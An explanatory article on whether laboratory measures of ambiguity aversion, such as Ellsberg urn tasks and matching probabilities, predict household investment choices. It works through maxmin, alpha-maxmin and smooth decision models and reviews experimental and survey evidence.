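# Does ambiguity aversion measured in the laboratory predict real financial behaviour?

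## What ambiguity aversion is and how it is measured

Ambiguity aversion is the preference for a bet with known odds over a comparable bet with unknown odds. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when people know the probabilities of the outcomes, as with a fair coin, and "ambiguity" when they do not, as with the return on a foreign share over the next ten years. Experimenters have measured ambiguity aversion since the 1960s, mostly by offering people bets on coloured balls. Financial economists have used it to explain why many households own no shares, or hardly any foreign ones.

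That use assumes that people who avoid ambiguous bets in an experiment also avoid ambiguous investments with their own money. In *Ambiguity attitudes*, a survey of the experimental literature, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) asked whether the people most averse to ambiguity in a decision task are also the most likely to avoid ambiguous investments. The available results were few and mixed, and they found "little evidence linking individual attitudes toward ambiguity to behavior outside the lab", a passage quoted by Bianchi and Tallon (2017) in *Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices*, their study of French investors. Within two years, large studies had matched experimental scores to household portfolios.

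### Ellsberg's two urns

The standard test comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), in which he asked people to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a ratio entirely unknown to the player. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. The player bets on a colour, draws one ball at random, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour and nothing otherwise.

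Most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black within either urn. Ellsberg then asked which urn they would rather use for a bet on red, and which for a bet on black. The majority chose Urn II both times, a small minority chose Urn I both times, and some were indifferent both times.

The majority's answers conflicted with the leading theory of the time, which the statistician L. J. Savage had set out in 1954. It holds that a rational person acts as if every event had a probability, even where no statistics exist, and that an observer can work out those probabilities from the person's bets. Let *p* be the probability the player assigns to drawing red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II for the bet on red implies that *p* is below ½. Every ball in Urn I is red or black, so black has probability 1 − *p*. Preferring Urn II for the bet on black therefore implies that 1 − *p*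 is below ½, which makes *p* greater than ½. No number meets both conditions. The minority who prefer Urn I for both bets also contradict the theory, because their choices again imply that *p* is both above and below ½.

How much players value money does not explain these choices, because all the bets pay the same prize. Guarding against the worst outcome does not explain them either, because the worst outcome is always $0. Ellsberg concluded that people respond to the quality of their information about the likelihoods, as well as to the prizes and the likelihoods themselves. He called this ambiguity and said it depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of the information. If players first draw two balls from Urn I and get one red and one black, they become less reluctant to use that urn, but some reluctance remains. A situation can also be ambiguous despite a large amount of evidence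 if the evidence conflicts.

Ellsberg's observations were informal. The stakes were imaginary, and many of the subjects were fellow theorists, including Savage, who broke his own axioms when Ellsberg tested him. Later experimenters have repeated the choice many times with real prizes, and the majority pattern has held up well for bets with an even chance of winning.

A natural reaction is that Urn I is just the riskier bet. For a bet that a player either wins or loses, this is a mistake, as Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, points out. Take a prize of 1. With a known chance *p*, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). When the player is unsure of *p*, the total variance is the average value of *p*(1 − *p*) plus the variance of *p* itself:

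(E[*p*] − E[*p*²]) + (E[*p*²] − E[*p*]²) = E[*p*](1 − E[*p*])

The E[*p*²] terms cancel, so the variance depends only on the expected chance of winning. If the player expects a 50% chance from both urns, the variance is ¼ for both. A share's return, however, can take many values, and doubt about its average return does add to the variance, so an investor may avoid an unfamiliar share out of ordinary risk aversion.

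Fear of worse odds does not fully explain why people avoid ambiguous bets. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) offered a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans a choice between a bet with known odds and an ambiguous bet that always had the better chance of winning. About 55% still chose the known odds, and the experimenters' checks suggested that misunderstanding was not the main reason. If that is right, urn tasks partly measure a dislike of not knowing the odds, regardless of how bad those odds might be. The models that link ambiguity aversion to portfolios do not describe this dislike.

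### Matching probabilities

A single choice between two urns classifies people as ambiguity averse, neutral or seeking. To relate the attitude to behaviour, researchers also need to measure its strength. They usually do this with the matching probability, which is the known chance of winning that a person finds exactly as attractive as the ambiguous bet.

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*, measured ambiguity aversion in an internet survey of 3,258 Americans. Respondents chose between Box K, with 50 purple and 50 orange balls, and Box U, with 100 balls in an unknown mix. Drawing a purple ball from the chosen box won $15. If a respondent chose Box K, the next question lowered its known chance of winning to 25%; if they chose Box U, it raised Box K's chance to 75%. Someone who prefers Box K at 50% but Box U at 25% must be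 indifferent at some chance in between, and up to four rounds of questions narrowed down that point.

Suppose a person finds a draw from the unknown box exactly as good as a known 40% chance of winning. Their matching probability is then 40%. Someone neutral towards ambiguity has no reason to favour either colour, so their matching probability would be 50%. The ambiguity aversion score is the difference, 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points. A matching probability of 55% would give a score of −5, which is mild ambiguity seeking.

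In the first round, 52% of the American sample were ambiguity averse, 10% were neutral and 38% were ambiguity seeking. The average score was only 1.8 points, but the standard deviation was 21.3 points, so a score of 10 is not far from the average. This wide spread makes it possible to test whether the scores predict real behaviour, because scores that barely differed could not explain why some households own shares and others do not.

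The method also keeps risk aversion out of the score. Suppose a researcher asked instead how much certain cash a person would accept in place of the ambiguous bet. A low answer could come from dislike of any gamble or from dislike of unknown odds, and nothing in the answer would separate them. With matching probabilities both options are gambles for the same prize. Write *u* for the value the person puts on $15, with nothing valued at zero, *w*(*q*) for the weight the person gives to a known chance *q*, and *W* for the weight given to the unknown box. At the point of indifference

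*w*(*q*) × *u* = *W* × *u*

and *u* drops out, however large or small it is. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, prove a stronger result for a broad class of models. People often distort known probabilities as well, and that distortion cancels too, so that the matching probability directly records how the person treats ambiguity relative to risk.

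Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can still be correlated across people. In the Dutch sample that Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker studied, more risk-averse people were somewhat less ambiguity-averse, while Bianchi and Tallon found no significant relation among their French investors. Researchers therefore measure risk aversion separately and control for it.

Distrust is harder to rule out by design. People who suspect that the experimenter has stocked the unknown box with losing balls will avoid it even if they are not ambiguity-averse. Researchers usually address this by letting people choose their winning colour. The Dutch survey did so, and only about 1% switched colours. The American survey fixed the colour, but a separate group of 250 people who could choose had an average matching probability of 47.9%, compared with 45.9% for a similar group who could not. This difference could easily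 be due to chance.

Whether the prizes are real matters more. Half the Dutch respondents could win €15 and the other half answered hypothetically. The hypothetical group leaned towards ambiguity seeking, almost entirely because of respondents with little education, and the group's answers rarely showed any relation to their economic decisions.

### A-insensitivity

To test chances other than 50%, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker also used an unknown urn with ten colours. A bet on one colour has a neutral chance of 10%, because nobody has a reason to favour any of the ten, and a bet that wins on any of nine colours has a neutral chance of 90%. The averages below are for the 666 respondents who played for real money and had complete records.

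| Neutral chance of winning | Average matching probability | Attitude on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | Seeking |
| 50% | 40% | Averse |
| 90% | 69% | Averse |

For the unlikely win, the average matching probability is more than double the neutral chance, whereas people who disliked ambiguity at every likelihood would have matching probabilities below the neutral chance in every row. The reason is a second component of ambiguity attitudes, a-insensitivity, which is the tendency to treat all ambiguous events as if they were close to fifty-fifty. This makes a 90% chance look worse than it is and a 10% chance look better. A person with strong a-insensitivity will therefore turn down an ambiguous bet that is likely to pay and take one that is unlikely to.

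Between the first and last rows of the table, the neutral chance rises by 80 points and the average matching probability by 47, which is about 59% of the full rise. The remaining 41% is the average a-insensitivity in the sample. However, the median respondent's matching probability was 10% for the unlikely win and 89% for the likely one, almost exactly neutral in both cases, so a minority with extreme answers produces much of the average a-insensitivity.

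Ambiguity aversion and a-insensitivity are nearly separate traits. Their correlation in the Dutch sample was 0.22, and aversion at the even chance was almost uncorrelated with a-insensitivity (0.04). A measure based only on a fifty-fifty urn, like the main one in the American survey, cannot capture a-insensitivity, so it would not show whether that trait keeps people out of the share market.

### Disliking ambiguity and perceiving it

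Perceived ambiguity is how unsure a person is about the probabilities of a particular event or asset. It can differ greatly between two people who dislike unknown odds equally. Suppose an analyst who has followed a company for years and a saver who has just heard of it both score 10 points on the urn task. The saver sees a wide range of possible odds and so has a reason to avoid investing in the company. The analyst sees a narrow range, so the same dislike has little effect on the decision.

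Urns are useful because they hold perceived ambiguity roughly constant. All subjects are told the same things about the urn, so differences in their answers should come mainly from their preferences. As Ellsberg noted, though, a subject can still speculate about how the experimenter filled it. With shares, people differ both in how much ambiguity they perceive and in the returns they expect. Someone who expects the market to fall will hold no shares, whatever they feel about unknown odds. Some models use a-insensitivity as a measure of perceived ambiguity, on the reasoning that people who know little about an event treat its odds as fifty-fifty.

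Attitudes to ambiguity may also depend on the source of uncertainty, such as an urn, a share price or a foreign index. *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* varied both the events and the prizes in its experiments. Attitudes changed with the source but not with the kind of prize, and they were closer to neutral for naturally occurring uncertainties than for urns. A score from an urn task may therefore overstate a person's aversion to ambiguity in shares, and the people most averse with urns may not be the most averse with shares.

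### What "predict" means

In this literature, ambiguity aversion predicts a financial choice if the two are correlated across people. Researchers score each person's ambiguity aversion on the task, record what the person owns, and test whether more ambiguity-averse people are less likely to own, say, shares, after controlling for other differences between people.

Those other differences are the controls. Dimmock and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education, income, wealth, type of pension plan and several other characteristics, and added questions on risk aversion, financial literacy and trust. Trust matters because a suspicious person may avoid both the unknown box and the stockbroker, and without a measure of trust, that suspicion would be mistaken for ambiguity aversion. In the Dutch sample, the full set of controls explained at most about 5% of the variation in any of the ambiguity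 measures, so the usual household characteristics cannot replace the score itself.

A relation between ambiguity aversion and financial behaviour that remains after controls may still not be causal. Researchers ask about urns partly to rule out reverse causation, since owning shares could change how people feel about uncertain share prices but is much less likely to change how they feel about drawing a purple ball. An unmeasured trait could still affect both urn answers and financial behaviour. "Predict" also doesn't imply that the attitude was measured before the behaviour. Dimmock and colleagues relate urn answers from the spring of 2012 to share sales that respondents had reported in May 2009, assuming that respondents already had the same attitude when they sold.

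An ambiguity aversion score also does not reliably predict whether a particular person owns shares. In the American survey, 23% of respondents held shares outside their retirement accounts, and people who scored one standard deviation higher (about 21 points) were 2 percentage points less likely to do so. By this estimate, about 23 of 100 people with average scores would own such shares, compared with about 21 of 100 people who are markedly more averse, so the best guess for any one person in either group is that they own none. Error in the scores may hide part of the true relation.

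## What theory says ambiguity-averse investors should do

With an Ellsberg urn, 50% is the natural probability to give either colour. A share offers no such starting point, so a dislike of unknown odds does not by itself determine whether a person should buy it, avoid it or bet against it. Economists have proposed several models of this decision, all of which assume that a person facing ambiguity considers several probabilities at once. The models differ in how the person combines them.

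### The maxmin model

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed the model behind most theoretical work on why people own no shares. In this model, someone with too little information to settle on one probability considers a set of them, works out what each option is worth on average under every probability in the set, and picks the option whose lowest average is highest. Economists therefore call the rule maxmin.

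The rule explains Ellsberg's result. Suppose a player thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is between ⅓ and ⅔. The lowest chance of winning is then ⅓ whether the player bets on red or black. This is below the known urn's ½, so the player prefers the known urn for both bets. These preferences are consistent because the player uses a different probability of red for each bet.

Judging every choice by its worst case need not be paranoid. As Epstein and Schneider (2010) point out in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, the set of probabilities considered includes only those the person takes seriously, and it can be much narrower than the set of logically possible ones. For example, Ellsberg's description allows an urn with no red balls, but a person who doesn't take that possibility seriously can leave it out.

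Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about choices. One, which matters a great deal for portfolios, is that a person who finds two bets equally good should like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, if a coin toss decides whether a player bets on red or black from the unknown urn, the player has exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, because the two bets hedge each other. An ambiguity-averse player values that hedge. A sure payment provides no hedge, so Gilboa and Schmeidler also assumed that mixing the same sure payment into two options never reverses a preference between them.

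### The no-trade range

Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 130 or 80 in a year, ignoring interest and dividends. If *p* is the chance of 130, the share's expected value is 80 + 50*p*. An investor who cares only about the average gain thinks *p* lies between 0.35 and 0.55, so the expected value lies between 97.5 and 107.5.

In a buyer's worst case, the share has an expected value of 97.5, an expected loss of 2.5. The investor could instead sell the share short, which means borrowing it, selling it now and buying it back in a year. A short seller loses when the price rises, so the worst case is an expected value of 107.5, an expected loss of 7.5. Staying out loses nothing, so the maxmin investor stays out. An investor who believed the midpoint, 0.45, would value the share at 102.5 and buy it.

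The maxmin investor would buy at any price below 97.5, sell short at any price above 107.5, and do neither in between. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, showed that ambiguity aversion produces such a range and that greater aversion widens it. Under standard theory there is exactly one price at which an investor neither buys nor sells short.

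Dow and Werlang described beliefs with weights that need not add up to one. *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) illustrates this with an asset that pays 3 in a good state and 1 in a bad state. The investor gives the good state a weight of 0.4 and the bad state 0.3, and the missing 0.3 reflects ambiguity. A buyer counts on receiving 1 and gives the extra 2 a weight of 0.4, for a value of 1.8. A short seller counts on owing 3 and gives a weight of 0.3 to the bad state, where the debt is 2 lower, for an expected debt of 2.4. The investor therefore does not trade at prices between 1.8 and 2.4. A maxmin investor who thought the chance of the good state lay between 0.4 and 0.7 would do the same.

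Chateauneuf and Ventura also found the weakest condition for the result in this type of model. The weights on an event and on its opposite must never add up to more than one, and the investor must not be risk seeking. Urn tasks measure a very similar sum. Someone with a matching probability of 40% for purple and 40% for orange gives the two colours a total weight of 80%, so over a range of prices they should refuse to trade an asset that pays out according to that urn. Whether they refuse to trade a share depends on the weights they give to that share's outcomes, which an urn task does not measure.

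### Why risk aversion alone does not keep people out

Most households in the American survey owned no shares outside their retirement accounts, and ordinary risk aversion has trouble explaining this. Let *m* be the return that an investor expects from shares above the safe interest rate, *s*² the variance of that return, and *y* the fraction of wealth in shares. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a common way to describe moderate risk aversion, Epstein and Schneider use an approximation in which the investor chooses *y* to maximise

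*y* × *m* − ½ × *s*² × *y*²

The best choice is to put a fraction *y* = *m*/*s*² of wealth in shares. With an expected extra return (*m*) of 4% and a standard deviation (*s*) of 20%, the investor puts all their wealth in shares. Doubling the variance cuts this to half, but no variance, however large, cuts it to zero if *m* is positive, because the penalty for risk depends on the square of the holding. In the first example, an investor with only 1% of their wealth in shares has an expected gain 200 times the penalty.

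Now suppose the investor does not know the expected extra return, but thinks it lies between *m* − *x* and *m* + *x*. A maxmin buyer uses the lowest figure, so the best holding becomes (*m* − *x*)/*s*². If *x* is 2 percentage points, the holding falls from 100% to 50%, and if *x* is 4 points or more, the investor owns no shares. Buying only a few shares does not avoid the penalty for ambiguity, *x* × *y*, because it shrinks in proportion to the holding, just as the expected gain does. The theory's two most basic predictions are therefore that ambiguity-averse people are less likely to own shares, and hold fewer if they do.

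Under this formula, an investor with an *m* of 4% and an *x* of 5 points owns no shares, and still owns none after good news raises *m* to 4.5%. Economists call this portfolio inertia. A large enough rise in *x* makes an investor who owns shares sell them all, even if *m* stays the same. The theory therefore predicts that ambiguity-averse people are more likely to sell in a financial crisis if the crisis makes future returns more ambiguous to them.

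Staying out of shares is attractive here partly because it involves no uncertainty. Epstein and Schneider also consider a saver whose money is in bonds, where inflation can erode the return. If shares tend to do well when bonds do badly, buying some shares reduces the saver's overall risk, so it takes more ambiguity to keep the saver out.

### Alpha-maxmin and the size of the range

A wider set of probabilities in the maxmin model could mean that a person knows less about the share, or that they dislike ambiguity more. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, set out to separate the two. They explain in an earlier version of the paper that if the set contains exactly the probabilities a person considers plausible, everyone in the maxmin model has the same extreme aversion to ambiguity.

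The alpha-maxmin model allows for milder attitudes by giving the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. (Some writers attach α to the best case.) A value of 1 is the maxmin rule, and 0 is complete optimism. For the share above, the investor's valuation is

α × 97.5 + (1 − α) × 107.5 = 107.5 − 10α

At a price of 100, the investor buys if α is below 0.75. An investor with an α of 0.6 is ambiguity-averse, because they give the worst case more weight than the best, but they still buy the share. They value it at 101.5, which is below the midpoint but above the price.

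Suppose next that the investor learns more about the company and narrows the range for *p* to between 0.43 and 0.47. The expected value now runs from 101.5 to 103.5, and even an investor with an α of 1 buys. The midpoint is still 102.5 and the investor's attitude has not changed. The valuation in both cases is

midpoint − (α − ½) × width

where the width is the distance between the highest and lowest expected values, 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. The attitude multiplies the perceived ambiguity, so it predicts nothing about a particular asset until perceived ambiguity is known.

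The urn score has the same problem, because it ranks people correctly by attitude only if they see roughly the same range of possible urns. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a matching probability of 38% for a fifty-fifty unknown urn, a score of 12 points. Anna thinks the chance of winning lies between 30% and 70%, a width of 40 points. Her score of 12 is (α − ½) × 40, so her α is 0.8. Ben thinks any chance from 0% to 100% is plausible, so his α is only 0.62. If both are offered the share at 100 and see the same range of 0.35 to 0.55, Anna values it at 99.5 and stays out, while Ben values it at 101.3 and buys.

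A researcher who wants to test the theory with real assets therefore has to measure the width as well. Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Online Appendix for Ambiguity Attitudes for Real-World Sources*, describe a version of alpha-maxmin that makes this possible. In their model, a person has a best guess of the probability but only partly trusts it. Someone whose best guess for *p* is about 0.44 and who trusts it 80% considers every probability from about 0.35 (0.8 × 0.44) to 0.55. The range is 0.20 wide because the person's trust is 20% short of complete. In this model, the width equals a person's a-insensitivity for that asset, so matching probabilities for several events can reveal both numbers.

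### The smooth model

Both rules above use only the ends of the range, so an investor who thinks 0.55 is much more likely to be right than 0.35 behaves the same way as one who thinks the reverse. In the smooth model, the investor weights each plausible probability by how credible it seems. The investor calculates the option's expected utility under each probability, transforms each result with a curve, φ, and averages the transformed values using the credibility weights. If φ is a straight line, the investor is neutral towards ambiguity. If it bends downwards, a bad result counts for more than an equally large good one, and the investor is ambiguity-averse. The weights describe the ambiguity the investor perceives, and φ describes the investor's attitude towards it.

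Suppose a risk-neutral investor thinks probabilities of 0.35 and 0.55 equally credible for the share that costs 100. Each share bought then brings an expected loss of 2.5 or an expected gain of 7.5. Suppose also that φ(*v*) = −e^(−*av*), where a larger *a* means greater ambiguity aversion. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best holding of ln 3/(10*a*), or about 0.11/*a* shares. An investor with an *a* of 0.1 buys about 1.1 shares, and one with an *a* of 1 buys about a tenth of a share. The holding approaches zero only as *a* grows without limit, and in that limit the smooth model becomes the maxmin model.

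The smooth model therefore predicts smaller holdings, but it does not by itself predict that anyone stays out of a market with a positive expected gain. Epstein and Schneider stress this difference. Investors in the smooth model adjust their holdings gradually to news, and ambiguity aversion works much like extra risk aversion. Trading costs could still keep people out. For the investor with an *a* of 1, the best holding is worth the same as a sure gain of 0.13, so a fee of 1 would deter them. For the investor with an *a* of 0.1, it is worth 1.3, so they would pay the fee.

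The prediction of smaller holdings has exceptions. Gollier (2011), in *Portfolio Choices and Asset Prices*, studied the smooth model with one safe and one uncertain asset and found that greater ambiguity aversion does not always reduce demand for the uncertain one. It reduces demand if the investor can rank the plausible distributions of returns by the monotone likelihood ratio order, which means that the higher a return is, the more likely it is under a better distribution relative to a worse one. A share with only two possible values always meets this condition, which is why the example above behaves as expected, but a share with many possible returns may not. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, used a different type of model, in which investors guard against errors in their own forecasts, and found that total holdings of risky assets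 could rise.

Economists disagree about whether the smooth model separates attitude from perception. Epstein and Schneider describe a thought experiment, devised by Larry Epstein, with two ambiguous urns. The player knows nothing about the first, and knows something about the second that favours neither colour. One would expect people to pay at least as much to bet on the second urn, but in many such cases the smooth model implies that they would pay more to bet on the first. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to Epstein, denies that the experiment poses a problem for the model. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the smooth model a new foundation. They gave particular attention to the case where a person believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities, which fits share returns better than it fits a single draw from an urn.

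### Foreign shares and the employer's shares

Home bias follows from alpha-maxmin if investors perceive more ambiguity abroad. Suppose a domestic and a foreign share each cost 100 and will each be worth 130 or 80. The investor's range for *p* is 0.43 to 0.47 for the domestic share and 0.35 to 0.55 for the foreign one, with a midpoint of 0.45 for both.

| α | Value of the domestic share | Value of the foreign share | At a price of 100 |
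|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102.5 | 102.5 | Buys both |
| 0.7 | 102.1 | 100.5 | Buys both, prefers the domestic share |
| 1.0 | 101.5 | 97.5 | Buys only the domestic share |

The investor does not expect higher returns at home, and the two shares are equally risky at the midpoint, so the bias comes entirely from the width of the ranges. An ambiguity seeker, with an α below 0.5, would prefer the foreign share. If an investor finds foreign markets less ambiguous, perhaps because they grew up abroad, ambiguity aversion should push them towards foreign shares.

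The same reasoning applies to an employer's shares. Employees see their company's products, managers and order books every day, so they may perceive a narrow range of possible outcomes for the company, whether or not their confidence is justified. Ambiguity aversion then pushes them towards their employer's shares and away from the rest of the market. Dimmock and colleagues list several theoretical papers that explain home bias or investment in own-company shares this way, including Uppal and Wang (2003) and Boyle, Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2012).

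In theory, ambiguity-averse investors should hold fewer foreign shares and more of their employer's shares. A risk-averse person, by contrast, should spread their money abroad and avoid their employer's shares, because one bankruptcy could take both their job and their savings. So if people with high ambiguity-aversion scores show the first pattern, the scores cannot simply be measuring risk aversion.

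### Under-diversification

Diversification reduces risk because the good luck of one company offsets the bad luck of another. Whether it reduces ambiguity depends on how an investor's doubts about different companies are connected.

Epstein and Schneider first consider an investor whose doubts about each company are independent, meaning that the worst case could be true for every company at once. A maxmin investor then assumes that it is, so if the lowest plausible extra return is 1% for each of 100 shares, it is also 1% for the whole portfolio. Spreading money equally over 100 shares with unrelated returns cuts the variance to a hundredth but leaves the penalty for ambiguity unchanged. If the investor instead believes that a very bad average return for one company limits how bad the averages of the others can be, the penalty shrinks, but more slowly than the variance, falling to a tenth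 with 100 shares.

The ambiguity of two assets can also cancel out completely. Suppose a bank splits a pool of mortgages into two parts, and an investor understands the whole pool but not how the payments divide between the parts. Each part is ambiguous on its own, but holding equal amounts of both removes the ambiguity, so an ambiguity-averse investor should diversify more.

The prediction for ordinary share portfolios therefore depends on which assets the investor finds ambiguous. In the model of Boyle, Garlappi, Uppal and Wang, an investor who finds the overall market much more ambiguous than a few familiar companies invests in those companies. Someone who trusts their view of the market but has no particular knowledge of any company should prefer a broad fund, and ambiguity aversion strengthens that preference. So Dimmock and colleagues expected ambiguity-averse shareholders to hold more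 individual shares only if they knew little about the overall market.

They also drew on the competence hypothesis of the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1991 that people dislike ambiguity much less in areas where they feel expert. On that view, a person who feels competent about shares may avoid the unknown urn but still buy shares. Urn scores should therefore predict share ownership best among people who feel they know little about shares.

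### Why avoiding ambiguity can mean more risk

An ambiguity-averse person who owns no shares usually bears little risk. Among people who do own shares, ambiguity aversion can increase risk, which is why Bianchi and Tallon examined the volatility of their investors' returns. Suppose a domestic and a foreign share fund each have a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns are unrelated. A portfolio split equally between them has a standard deviation of about 14%. An investor who puts the same total in the domestic fund alone, because the foreign fund's odds are unclear, faces the full 20%.

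The saver whose bonds are exposed to inflation faces a similar trade-off. Buying shares would offset some of the inflation risk but expose the saver to ambiguity about their return. A strongly ambiguity-averse saver keeps only the bonds and bears all the inflation risk.

A volatile portfolio is therefore not evidence that its owner tolerates ambiguity. Total risk also depends on how much the person invests. If the investor in the example responded to ambiguity by moving half their money into cash and keeping the other half in the domestic fund, the portfolio's standard deviation would be only 10%.

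### The predictions and their conditions

The table shows how greater ambiguity aversion is expected to affect each choice among people with the same wealth, risk aversion and average expectations.

| Financial choice | Predicted effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Owning any shares | Less likely | The plausible range of extra returns on shares includes zero (maxmin), or buying involves a fixed cost (smooth model) |
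| Fraction of wealth in shares | Lower | The person perceives ambiguity about shares; in the smooth model, Gollier's ranking of the distributions is sufficient |
| Owning foreign shares | Less likely | Foreign shares seem more ambiguous than domestic ones |
| Owning the employer's shares | More likely | The employer seems less ambiguous than other companies |
| Holding a few individual shares instead of a broad fund | More likely | A few familiar companies seem less ambiguous than the market; the effect reverses if the market seems clearer |
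| Volatility of the portfolio | Higher | The person concentrates on familiar assets without cutting their total investment much |
| Selling shares in a crisis | More likely | The crisis widens the range of returns the person considers plausible |
| Trading after minor news | Less likely | The person follows a maxmin-type rule and is at a holding, such as zero, where a small change would expose them to more ambiguity |

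## Investment choices inside the laboratory

People differ in how ambiguous they find real shares, but in a laboratory everyone gets the same information about the odds. Krahnen, Ockenfels and Wilde (2013), in *Ambiguity aversion*, point out that real situations usually combine risk and ambiguity, which researchers can hardly separate, whereas an experimenter can change the amount of ambiguity and know exactly how much there is.

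In one experiment, participants named prices for assets with different amounts of ambiguity. A randomly drawn price then decided whether the participant traded, so nobody could gain by naming a price other than their true valuation. Valuations fell as ambiguity rose. At maximum ambiguity, the median discount was 25–30% compared with no ambiguity. Participants differed widely, and the maxmin rule did not describe them well.

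### Dividing money among assets

In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) studied how people divide a budget among assets, as investors usually do. Their subjects, 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, each made 50 decisions about three assets, only one of which would pay out. Subjects knew that the second asset had a one-third chance of paying, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the first and third. Prices changed at random between decisions. At the end, the computer picked one decision and paid the subject what it had earned, at 50 cents a token.

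In an urn task, the experimenter fixes how much ambiguity a person faces, but subjects in this experiment could remove it by holding equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets. For example, someone with 40 tokens in the risky asset and 30 in each ambiguous one has a one-third chance of receiving 40 tokens and a two-thirds chance of receiving 30, whatever the unknown proportion is.

Ordinary risk aversion also leads people to even out their holdings, but it does so for every pair of assets, so Ahn and colleagues compared the pairs. They excluded portfolios that were completely safe or that a risk-neutral person might choose. Subjects split their holdings of the two ambiguous assets almost equally (between 45:55 and 55:45) in 32.4% of the remaining portfolios, compared with 26.4% and 28.2% for the two pairs that combined an ambiguous asset with the risky one. The difference of 4 to 6 percentage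 points suggests some ambiguity aversion, but it is small.

They then estimated an α for each subject, as in the alpha-maxmin model. Suppose someone holds equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets and considers buying one more unit of the first. They pay for it by giving up *r* units of the third, where *r* is the price of the first asset divided by the price of the third. The extra unit pays in what is now the better ambiguous outcome, which has a weight of 1 − α, and the loss falls on the worse one, which has a weight of α. The trade is worthwhile only if 1 − α is greater than α × *r*. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, so an ambiguity-averse subject keeps equal amounts whenever *r* lies between

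(1 − α)/α and α/(1 − α)

This is the laboratory counterpart of the no-trade range. The table applies the formula to the estimates.

| Position among the subjects | Estimated α | Price ratios at which the subject holds equal amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.506 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 75th percentile | 0.562 | 0.78 to 1.28 |
| 90th percentile | 0.632 | 0.58 to 1.72 |

The median subject reacted to almost any difference in price, while subjects near the top of the distribution ignored large ones. No subject had an α of 1, the value the maxmin model assumes. The smooth model does not explain why subjects so often held exactly balanced amounts, because it predicts this only at a negligible set of prices.

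By this measure, 38 of the 154 subjects (25%) were significantly ambiguity-averse and 15 (10%) were significantly ambiguity-seeking. For the other 101, Ahn and colleagues could not reject ambiguity neutrality.

Many subjects also evened out their holdings of asset pairs that included the risky asset more than the basic model allowed. The reason may be pessimism, meaning that a person gives too much weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. When Ahn and colleagues estimated pessimism separately, only about 10% of subjects were still significantly ambiguity-averse, and for 64% they could not reject the standard theory, which includes neither trait. Ignoring pessimism would therefore have overstated the number of ambiguity-averse people.

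Mild ambiguity aversion can be lost in the noise of 50 decisions, so failing to reject neutrality does not show that a subject is neutral. In an experiment Yoram Halevy published in 2007, only 28 of 142 subjects behaved as if neutral. Ahn and colleagues attribute part of the gap between his result and theirs to his assumption that people choose without error, under which any departure from neutrality counts as an attitude toward ambiguity rather than a mistake.

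Like urn scores, the estimates depend on how much ambiguity people perceive. Ahn and colleagues assumed that every subject considered the full range of possible odds, from zero to two-thirds for each ambiguous asset. A subject at the 75th percentile who considered only the middle half of that range would have an α of about 0.62 instead of 0.56.

### When investors trade with each other

A computer set the prices in the Berkeley experiment, but in a market prices come from other investors, and ambiguity-averse people might have no influence on them if others trade in their place. Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010), in *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, examined this possibility with a theoretical model and an experiment in which participants traded assets with each other, including some that paid out in states with unknown probabilities.

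As the maxmin and alpha-maxmin models predict, traders who were sufficiently ambiguity-averse refused to hold ambiguous portfolios.

Ambiguity-averse traders who insist on holding equal amounts of two ambiguous assets can still affect prices, because they leave more of the risk to traders who are willing to bear it. If a market has ten traders and 60 more units of one asset than of the other, each trader holds 6 extra units of the more plentiful asset when everyone shares the imbalance equally. If four traders insist on equal amounts of both, the other six must hold 10 extra units each, and they will do so only if the plentiful asset is cheaper.

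Market data have a drawback for measuring individual attitudes. As Ahn and colleagues note, researchers cannot observe what the traders believe.

Rakesh Sarin and Martin Weber found in 1993 that ambiguous assets sold for less than risky ones in laboratory auctions, particularly when both were on sale at the same time. Kocher and Trautmann (2013), in *Selection into auctions for risky and ambiguous prospects*, let people choose which kind of asset to bid for in first-price sealed-bid auctions, where everyone bids in secret and the highest bidder pays their own bid.

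In Kocher and Trautmann's experiment, most people chose to bid for the risky asset rather than the ambiguous one, so the ambiguous auctions had fewer bidders, as participants expected. Fewer competitors and a general dislike of ambiguity should both have lowered the ambiguous asset's price, yet the two assets sold for the same amount. Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion were positively correlated, which suggests that the people who bid for the ambiguous asset were unusually tolerant of risk. Such people would tend to value any gamble more highly, and their higher bids may have offset the smaller number of bidders.

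Anyone who saw only the prices would have concluded that ambiguity did not matter, although it had strongly affected who took part. The same could happen in the share market. If the most ambiguity-averse households own no shares, prices mostly reflect everyone else's attitudes, and researchers need data on individual households to detect the aversion.

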